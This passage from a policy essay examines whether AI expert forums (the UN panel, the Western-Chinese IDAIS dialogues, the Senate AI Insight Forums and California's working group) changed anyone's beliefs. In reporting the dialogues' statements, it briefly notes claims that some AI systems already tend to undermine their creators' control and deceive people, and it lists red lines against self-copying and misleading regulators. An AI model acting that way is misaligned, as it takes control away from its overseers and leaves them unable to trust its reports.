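The panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The European Union stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Despite its vote in February, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth, liberty and adopting AI.

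Under the broker hypothesis, such a report could matter even if no expert changed their mind, because governments might change theirs. So far there is little sign of this. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Afterwards, the diplomats who chaired the meeting identified four areas of emerging convergence. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI's promise depends on building capacity as well as weighing risks, and that divides in infrastructure and skills determine who benefits. Governments' priorities seem to have changed little, though five days was very little time to absorb a report.

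Some specialists were more positive. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in late July, where participants said the report had given the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Participants also saw views on AI's risks converging across international meetings, partly because the UN report and the International AI Safety Report covered many of the same issues. But Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and co-chaired the UN panel, which cites that earlier report repeatedly, including for its account of alignment failures. The two reports are therefore not independent, and some of the convergence may come from one group of experts reaching two audiences.

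### Does the American refusal cost the panel its prestige?

Under the forum hypothesis, a forum must be prestigious enough that experts from opposing coalitions feel they have to take part. By the usual signs, the panel is. Thousands of people applied, its co-chairs hold a Nobel Peace Prize and a Turing Award, and almost every government that voted supported it. American opposition didn't keep American scientists out, because members don't represent governments and the United States therefore had no seat to leave empty. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both professors at American universities, are members, as are the four employees of American technology companies.

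However, the refusal probably makes the panel less able to attract or influence the people it most lacks, the accelerationists. An AI ethics scholar or a safety researcher gains standing by joining a UN panel, but an accelerationist who wants influence in Washington has no such incentive, because the US government regards the panel as illegitimate and has adopted much of the accelerationists' position. They can also ignore the panel's findings without losing standing among their allies. The Secretary-General had to choose from people who applied, so he couldn't have appointed prominent opponents who hadn't, even if he had wanted them.

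American cooperation also affects what evidence the panel can get. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Officials and outside researchers mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The panel has no power to demand more, and a hostile American government is unlikely to do so on its behalf.

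The panel's future is also uncertain. Its members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review that begins in 2027. The Global Dialogue, where the panel presents its work, currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

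## The International Dialogues on AI Safety between Western and Chinese scientists

Bengio also helped to start a smaller and more private series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Since 2023, scientists from China and the West have met five times to discuss how to prevent an AI catastrophe, and published a joint statement each time. Scientists whose governments are rivals can still belong to the same coalition, so these meetings are not necessarily a test of the framework's hypotheses, which are about learning between rival coalitions.

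### The five meetings

The scientists Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. Yao is the only Turing Award winner in China, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum now organises the dialogues and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the group's first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, to 18–20 October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories to the group's statement. They released it on 31 October, just before the Bletchley summit, hoping to inform talks between governments.

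The later meetings mostly kept this format and added sessions with policymakers and executives. In Beijing in March 2024, participants spent a day discussing risks, research and regulation, and agreed on a statement. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). In Venice that September, policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined them on the second day. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on AI systems that deceive people, and participants again met Chinese officials and executives afterwards. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026.

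IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Bengio, Russell, Yao and the governance researcher Gillian Hadfield as signatories to each of the first four statements. Hinton signed every statement from the second through the Shanghai statement. Some signatories came from companies, including ByteDance, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Anthropic.

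Fynn Heide, one of the organisers, co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which draws on research into "track II diplomacy", or unofficial talks between people from different countries. Its aim was for organisers to make these events as effective as possible at reducing large-scale risks from AI. By that standard, a dialogue can succeed without changing any participant's mind, as long as it helps governments to cooperate. The model is Pugwash, a series of conferences that began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits Pugwash with helping to achieve several treaties on nuclear weapons.

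### What each statement added

The statements contain recommendations, mostly to governments, and do not bind anyone who signed them.

| Meeting | Main danger | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | Misuse now, loss of control later | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
| Beijing, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Five specific red lines, with access to world markets only for countries whose rules enforce them |
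| Venice, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | A global emergency plan, proof of safety before release, research on verifying what developers and states claim |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate standards, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | Legally binding thresholds for testing and delaying models, identity checks for users, screening of DNA orders |

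The signatories at Ditchley Park wanted "clear red lines" but didn't specify any. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Beijing, specified five. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

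IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, repeated the Ditchley Park signatories' earlier description of AI safety as a global public good. The Chinese text from Ditchley Park, though, called it something closer to a "common interest" of the world, and only the Venice version used the standard Chinese term for a public good. Two months before the Venice meeting, several Chinese institutions had published a paper describing AI safety as a global public good. Its lead drafter was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who took part in the dialogues from the Beijing meeting onwards. The idea may therefore have started as a phrase in a joint statement, been developed in China and then been brought back to the group. This would be a real exchange of ideas, but it could have happened without any disagreement.

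The more important addition in Venice was a call for verification techniques that would let states check each other's claims, for example by auditing developers or building monitoring into AI chips. The signatories also asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Of the dialogues' statements, this one dealt most directly with distrust between countries.

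The Venice meeting also left a rare sign of disagreement. At Ditchley Park and in Beijing, the signatories had asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Venice text that Gardels published says funding for independent safety research should eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development, but the official text says only "a significant fraction". Presumably somebody objected to the number, but no public account explains who did or whether the others were persuaded.

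The London statement moved furthest from the earlier ones. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the full text. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with few resources would have some of the hacking abilities that only states had possessed. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of several future dangers. They also limited the statement to attacks by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. This was a much easier subject than attacks by China and the United States on each other, because both governments have reason to fear non-state attackers.

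### National rivals and coalition rivals

The framework defines a coalition by shared policy core beliefs and coordination, not by nationality. In May 2023, five months before the first dialogue, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other leading figures in Chinese academia and industry signed the same statement on extinction risk as Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Zeng then attended the dialogue at Ditchley Park. The core of the group therefore already agreed on how serious the problem was.

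They also coordinate, having met repeatedly, written joint proposals and presented them to officials. In 2024, Yao and Xue co-wrote an article with Bengio in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. By these criteria, the regular participants look more like a single transnational coalition than like two rival ones, and the learning among them is mostly between allies. The conflict hypothesis concerns conflict between coalitions, and there seems to have been little of that at the meetings, despite the intense conflict between the participants' governments.

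Allies from rival countries can still disagree about secondary beliefs, and their disagreements may follow national interests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a plausible example. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have released powerful ones, so restricting such releases could considerably harm China's interests. The London signatories nevertheless said that delaying a dangerous release is particularly important for open-weight models, since developers can't withdraw them once they are released.

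Western participants may not have persuaded their Chinese colleagues. The group had wanted governments to register open-source copies of powerful models since 2023. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found from a new roadmap for technical standards that Chinese officials were also growing more worried about misuse of open models by October 2025.

The statements from Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice and London avoid the most divisive national questions. None of them mentions American limits on selling advanced chips to China, or how either country's armed forces should use AI. Leaving these out was probably wise for a group that wanted to influence both governments. However, learning between Chinese and Western participants as national rivals would have been easiest to see on these questions.

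A test of learning between coalitions would need different guests, such as a Chinese official who puts economic growth first or an American who thinks that slowing down would let China win. Some such people have attended the dialogues, but mainly to hear the conclusions on the second day. The company executives who signed are a partial exception, though they may have accepted the invitation because they already agreed.

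### What participants said before and after

Nobody seems to have surveyed participants before and after a dialogue, so the evidence comes from their public remarks. Several Chinese participants had expressed similar concerns well before the first meeting. In 2019, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. In 2021, a government advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control.

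Yao was presumably worried about AI before the first dialogue, since he helped convene it, though his best-known warning came after the first two. In July 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

The Western participants' remarks are no more revealing. Bengio called the Beijing meeting an "extraordinary opportunity" to bring experts together and said the leading countries in AI needed to collaborate. He didn't mention any view that the meeting had changed. He and others may have learned that prominent Chinese scientists shared their fears, which could have made them more hopeful about an agreement between governments. But as with the joint essay, they would have found that they already agreed with the Chinese scientists rather than been persuaded by them.

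The clearest change in the group's shared position came in Shanghai. Earlier statements had treated AI that escapes human control as a future problem, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, whose chief executive was one of the signatories, cited this sentence as a sign of greater urgency but noted that much of the rest echoed earlier statements.

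This is a change in a secondary belief, but the growing number of published experiments on deception by AI probably caused it, and Chinese and Western scientists could read those without meeting. Zheng Nanning, a prominent Chinese scientist who had briefed China's Politburo in April, was not among the signatories but expressed a similar concern that same week. He warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. According to Concordia, he had not spoken publicly about such risks before.

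### Whether Chinese participants were following their government

Sceptics can explain the Chinese signatures in two ways. The signatories may have formed their views at home before any dialogue, or they may be expressing state policy, which would make their signatures strategic positioning. The second explanation has some basis, since Xue advises China's State Council and two signatories in Shanghai came from a state research academy. Chinese university presidents are also generally Communist Party officials, and research priorities tend to follow national ones.

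*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed study of these experts, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. Singer and colleagues think the party supports international work on AI safety largely because it wants to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority is economic growth. But they judge that the experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe. Guest and Heide had earlier written about such dialogues, so Guest may have been inclined to see them favourably.

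These experts were more likely trying to influence state policy than only repeating it. Some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s, whereas the government's early AI rules were mainly meant to control politically sensitive content. Yao has also given his warnings in China, where they could be awkward for a government that wants rapid development.

Yet this reply strengthens the first explanation. If the Chinese experts were worried before their government was, most of them were also worried before the dialogues began. The same is true of Bengio, Hinton and Russell, so this isn't specific to China. People usually accept an invitation to a meeting on preventing catastrophe because they already think one is possible.

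### Effects on governments

The dialogues could still matter under the broker hypothesis if they changed what officials believe. The organisers reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines, but the officials might just have been polite. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Hinton met Politburo member Chen Jining and a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts of those meetings don't reveal which risks they discussed.

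Chinese policy moved in the direction that participants wanted. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing dialogue, the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety. However, the official explanation referred to employment, privacy and international norms, not loss of control. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng had all helped build it. At least when it began, the association mainly represented China abroad and did not test Chinese models.

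Singer and colleagues trace the association to several influences, including the 2023 extinction statement, the Bletchley summit and the creation of the British and American institutes. International forums helped these experts by making AI safety a more legitimate subject in China. The dialogues probably contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the other influences. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, attributed the convergence between Chinese and Western views on the risks of advanced AI to developments inside Britain and China. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes the safety concerns of China's leaders as rising but still mixed up with geopolitical competition.

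MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that by July 2026 Xi Jinping was publicly calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". The chair's statement from that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) also warned of threats to critical infrastructure, which the London signatories had stressed in April. Both concerns have an obvious possible cause other than the dialogues. Anthropic had revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model that April, and ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits Mythos with putting AI safety back on the US-China agenda.

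There is less evidence that the dialogues influenced the American government. The London signatories wanted legally binding testing requirements, not voluntary commitments alone. Less than two months later, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

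The US and Chinese governments began their own dialogue on AI in September 2026, around Xi's visit to the White House, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks had signed the Shanghai statement a year earlier. If officials want specific proposals for those talks, the scientists have three years' worth to offer. It would be easier to credit the scientists' dialogues with an effect if negotiators adopted one of their more distinctive proposals, such as the Beijing red line against AI copying itself.

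## The US Senate forums and California's expert group

The scientists in the international dialogues agreed on a text before presenting it to officials. At the nine AI Insight Forums in the autumn of 2023, by contrast, American senators were in the room while experts with opposing views discussed AI. The forums are a good place to test the broker hypothesis because the senators could learn from the experts even if the experts didn't learn from each other. A year later, California instead gave the dispute to a small group of academics.

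### How the forums worked

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, ran the forums with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. VentureBeat reported that he wanted industry leaders and sceptics to spend a day "batting this around with each other". Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023) quotes him saying that legislators' job was to listen to the experts and then turn their ideas into legislation. In May 2024, the four senators published a policy roadmap as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They wrote that more than 150 experts had taken part, and that they had moderated the forums themselves so that the experts could challenge each other candidly.

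The first Senate forum gave rival coalitions little opportunity to learn from each other. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* describes a plan for two three-hour sessions of guided questions with 22 participants. More than 65 senators came, but they weren't allowed to ask questions, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). One participant, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, had three minutes to speak, Marie Claire reported. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* argued that prepared remarks would do little to help legislators who wanted to explore the issues.

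The forums were also closed to the press and public. Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a terrible precedent, but Mike Capps, a technology executive who attended the seventh forum, thought it helped. In *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023), he said that nobody was trying to create a partisan moment for television. He was also impressed by the senators' questions, so the rule of silence seems to have applied only at the start.

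Later forums were smaller and freer, but still short. Sixteen people shared two hours at the fourth forum, or seven and a half minutes each if they split the time equally. Only five people on the official guest lists came to more than one forum.

The balance between industry and its critics varied a lot from forum to forum. The figures for the eighth forum come from sorting the official guest list, and the other figures are Miller's.

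| Forum | Guests | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| First: opening session | 22 | About 60% from prominent technology companies |
| Third: workforce | 15 | Five union leaders, four from industry, three academics, three from think tanks |
| Fourth: high-impact uses | 16 | Included seven from industry, three academics and two from civil society |
| Eighth: catastrophic risk | 17 | Seven from companies and investment firms, five from universities, five from nonprofits, think tanks and a union body |
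| Ninth: national security | 21 | Two from civil society and one union leader, with most of the rest from technology and defence |

Miller counted 44 people from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities across the first six forums. This mix was more balanced than that of the Senate Judiciary Committee's public hearings on AI in the same period. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in those hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

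### The show of hands

At the first forum, Schumer asked everyone whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He told reporters afterwards that everyone raised their hands, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and several civil rights leaders. Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* reports that the participants disagreed about what that role should be. Some wanted licensing or compulsory testing, and they differed on whether to create a new federal agency.

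The vote isn't evidence that anyone learned anything, because nobody had asked the participants the same question beforehand. Several of them already favoured regulation. Musk had signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed a licensing agency when he testified to the Senate that May. The vote was also taken by show of hands, so any chief executive who disagreed would have had to show it in front of his competitors and dozens of the people who might regulate him.

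The question was vague enough that people could say yes for opposite reasons. Someone who wants the government to license powerful models could agree, as could someone who wants it only to enforce existing consumer law. Later descriptions of the agreement were even broader. The day after the second forum, Schumer reported a consensus that government "has to be involved on AI" in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. In the roadmap, the senators wrote that participants at the first forum agreed that government should foster innovation while setting appropriate guardrails. An opponent of nearly all regulation could accept either version if "involved" meant paying for research.

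One such opponent, the investor Marc Andreessen, attended the second forum. The week before, he had published a manifesto that, in Miller's description, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. TIME reported that Schumer asked for another show of hands at the forum, this time on federal funding. According to the roadmap, everyone supported at least the spending that a national commission had recommended in 2021. Investors and academics both benefit from research funding, so neither had to persuade the other.

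Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped draft the White House's proposed AI bill of rights, thought the first vote moved the discussion from whether to regulate to what to regulate and how. But the vote didn't commit anyone to a position. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi described Altman at a later hearing as opposing all meaningful regulation.

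### The session on catastrophic risk

The eighth forum, on 6 December, had the best mix of rivals of any case so far. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came from the catastrophic-risk camp. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, was there to press for attention to existing harms. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, and Martin Casado, of Andreessen's firm, either thought fears of catastrophe were exaggerated or were wary of regulating the technology.

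The participants had two hours, one for risks and one for solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked them to avoid the usual comparisons with electricity and nuclear power. He then gave each of them up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence would be disastrous for humanity, and their "p(hope)". There is no record that he asked again at the end, so the answers can't show whether the discussion changed anyone's estimate. The answers were also hard to compare. Bourgon's was in double digits, some people said zero and others declined to answer. Russell objected that doom is a decision problem, since people will decide what happens.

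Written statements give a better record of where people started. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) explains that participants had to submit their statements before the event, so the statements can't contain replies to anything said there. Russell (2023) based part of *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* on testimony he had given in July. A second statement from each participant a few months later would have been easy to collect and far more informative.

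Ng's statement does answer his rivals, because he had already talked to many of them. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, wrote that he had spoken with leading experts who feared extinction and "I just don't get it". He illustrated how to estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities for the next hundred years:

- a top AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (under 0.1%);
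- other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (under 1%);
- it gains the means to kill everyone (under 1%).

Multiplied together, Ng's estimates for the three steps give a probability of less than one in ten million. He called the exercise hypothetical and admitted that its assumptions were debatable. For illustration, a worried expert might put the steps at 10%, 50% and 20% and get 1%, which is more than 100,000 times higher. Setting out the steps would at least have shown the two where they disagreed. The second step is the most promising for resolving a disagreement, because researchers can test how well AI systems detect misbehaviour by other AI systems. With 17 people and an hour for risks, there was little time to do this.

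Participants did answer each other on some points, including whether warnings about AI were a way for large companies to win rules that would keep out competitors. Ng had made this accusation in his statement, adding that nonprofits raise money by frightening people. Attendees told Miller that the room quickly dismissed the theory about companies. Russell observed that the people who put the risk at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Each side was attributing the other's beliefs to money, which resembles the devil shift, although financial interests can bias people. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who took part, still called the discussion constructive.

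No participant seems to have reported changing their mind. In October, Ng had called the threat of human extinction overblown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a letter to his readers a week after the forum, he still worried that regulators would stifle innovation in the name of safety. He was impressed by how many smart people in government were paying attention.

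Haven's position already overlapped with that of the catastrophic-risk camp before the meeting. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) argued that doomsday scenarios can't be proved or disproved and should not distract Congress from present harms. She also wrote that compulsory testing and the option not to use an AI system would protect people against both kinds of danger. She and the catastrophic-risk camp thus agreed on policy measures despite having different priorities, as did the *AI 2027* authors and their critics in their joint essay.

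At other forums, too, participants rebutted each other, but none were reported to have changed their minds. At the fourth, a labour leader answered the head of a facial recognition company that such tools had also unmasked protesters. At the second, Max Tegmark, who had helped write the pause letter, tried to raise the race to build superintelligence. He told TIME that another attendee shut him down, and he compared the attitude to climate denial. Deborah Raji attended the first forum alongside Musk and Altman. Three weeks later she published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future", whose title suggests that she hadn't adopted their concerns about the future.

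### What the senators learned

The senators were more willing than the experts to say they had learned something. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected the first forum to be "a nothingburger" but found it extremely helpful. Young had expected more disagreement over the role of government. After the eighth forum, Schumer said some participants were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. Most of these remarks are about where experts stood, which is useful for a broker to know but doesn't amount to a change in belief about AI.

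Young came closest to describing a new way of thinking about the problem. Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* quotes him saying that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that legislators needed a method for measuring them. Five months later, the four senators' roadmap encouraged Senate committees to develop standard methods for testing risk. The senators had heard proposals to regulate models by the computing power used to train them or, as Ng preferred, by how they are used, and they recommended rules based on what a model can do. The forums may well have led them to this middle position, but there is no clear record of what any of them thought about the question beforehand.

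The roadmap's most specific figure is easier to trace. The senators wanted non-defence spending on AI to reach at least $32 billion a year. Chowdhury told Roll Call that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had suggested this number at the first forum. Schmidt had also chaired the commission that recommended it in 2021, so if the senators learned the figure at the forums, it came from someone who had been promoting it for two years.

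Their plans for regulation became less ambitious. In June 2023 Schumer said that government must act quickly to regulate AI companies (Jalonick, 2023, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'*). In September he told Axios (2023) that legislation would take more than weeks but shouldn't take years. By December he didn't expect to legislate in every area. The roadmap mostly encourages committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" things. For example, it asks them to work out when it would be justified to require testing of models before release. It also asks them to define artificial general intelligence and assess how likely and how dangerous it is.

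This could reflect learning, if experts convinced the senators that the questions were harder than they had thought. It could equally reflect the difficulty of getting two parties and several committees to agree in an election year. The four had promised to identify areas of consensus, so they had a reason to leave out whatever divided them.

Critics objected that so many meetings had produced so little. The AI Now Institute and other civil society groups published a "shadow report" to the roadmap, "Put the Public in the Driver's Seat". They thought the roadmap favoured industry and offered money for AI instead of enforceable protections. Some of their allies had been guests at the forums, so they complained less about access than about whether the senators had acted on what they heard.

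No comprehensive AI law passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. In July 2025, all four senators joined a 99–1 vote to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the majority was so large that their votes are little evidence of the forums' influence. Senator Mark Kelly, who also attended, recalled the forum at an event recorded in Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026). He remembered about twenty people speaking for five minutes each, after which "nothing happened". His office then consulted AI companies, utilities and universities and wrote its own policy paper. He seems to have learned more from those conversations than from the forum.

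### California's working group

California's experts had a narrower job and more time. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. He asked three academics to help develop an alternative: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. They went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

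The group included people with different priorities. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would harm academic research and open-source software. Raji was an author, as was Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. However, the best-known scientists who had supported the bill, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, were not authors. Almost all the authors were academics or policy researchers, so professional norms were strong. But the companies and campaigners who had fought over SB 1047 could only comment from outside.

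The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report recommended more transparency from developers, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents, but it endorsed no particular bill. In the final version, the group wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and evidence for loss-of-control concerns had grown since the draft, partly because of companies' own tests. This was a change on a contested question, but the group did not credit it to a rival coalition. The group published no dissents, and nobody seems to have recorded what individual authors believed before they joined.

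### From the report to SB 53

Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, in July 2025 to reflect the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September. Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 shows which ideas could have come from the group.

| Recommendation in June 2025 | In SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | In SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about safety | Developers write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy | Large developers publish a safety framework, and developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
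| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting of incidents | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days |
| Independent assessment | Yearly audits | No audits required |

All four recommendations had a counterpart in the vetoed bill. Wiener had also put whistleblower protections into SB 53 by the end of February, before the group published its draft. The group therefore contributed few new ideas to the law. It probably did more to make old ones acceptable, since the governor, who had vetoed a similar bill, could now cite experts he had chosen.

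Newsom is the most plausible example of a broker who learned. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He had criticised a similar feature of SB 1047 in his veto. The group may have persuaded him that such a threshold was reasonable for transparency rules. But SB 53 was also much less burdensome for companies. It left out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. He could therefore have signed SB 53 without changing his mind.

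The same is true of the companies. OpenAI and Meta had opposed SB 1047, but both responded fairly positively when SB 53 was signed. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support after amendments, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. A company that objects to liability and audits but already publishes a safety framework would naturally prefer SB 53. Andreessen's firm continued to argue that Congress, not individual states, should regulate AI developers.

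The July version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. It would have been a harder test of whether opponents had changed their beliefs, because the working group favoured outside assessment and the rule would have imposed a real burden.

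## Whether the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk camps are too hostile to learn from each other

Members of the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk camps have worked on some of the same panels and reports, but some of their best-known figures have spent years publicly attacking each other's priorities. Under the conflict hypothesis, rivals can fail to learn from each other either because of hostility like this or because they ignore each other.

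### Signs of low, moderate and high conflict

The framework has no agreed scale for conflict, but its account of how rivals behave suggests four observable signs.

| Sign | Low conflict | Moderate conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat | Each camp barely notices what the other wants | The other camp's success would have some costs | The other camp's success would defeat one's main aims |
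| Attributed motives | Nobody has given them much thought | Opponents are sincere but mistaken | Opponents are dishonest, self-interested or dangerous |
| Sharing a platform | The camps have no reason to meet | Members attend and argue | Members refuse, or come only to denounce |
| Money and attention | The camps have separate funders and audiences | They compete for some of the same ones | Each treats the other's gains as its own losses |

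These signs can conflict. For example, people may think their opponents are paid by industry and still serve on a committee with them.

### The public dispute since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asks whether we should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace us. It also cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models.

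All four objected within days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, which they had proposed themselves, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. It calls for regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

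Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Later criticism went further. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender accused companies of using talk of extinction to misdirect regulators, and accused "AI doomers" of citing junk science to promote a fantasy. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the label "TESCREAL" for a group of ideologies they consider deeply problematic, including longtermism, which gives great weight to the welfare of future generations. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* applies the label to both accelerationists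 and people who fear AI will kill everyone, although it describes both groups as sincere. Anyone who accepts that grouping will tend to see safety researchers as opponents rather than possible allies against the industry.

The catastrophic-risk camp also has dismissive habits. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the examples of calling AI ethics researchers "AI capability deniers" and treating the problems they study as non-technical and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future.

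The public dispute is high-conflict, judging by the motives people attribute to their opponents. The evidence on whether the two camps will take part in the same forums is more mixed. Alondra Nelson and Deborah Raji both contributed to Bengio's International AI Safety Report, and the UN's panel also has members from both camps. None of the four people who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" is listed as an author of the report's January 2025 edition, but it isn't clear whether anyone invited them.

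Many people also reject the choice between the camps. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* covers a statement against AI harms whose signatories included Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Nelson shared it, quoting a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the two-sided picture a caricature and sets out where the camps really differ and where they are similar. The conflict may therefore be milder among other members than the loudest ones make it look.

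### The best arguments on each side

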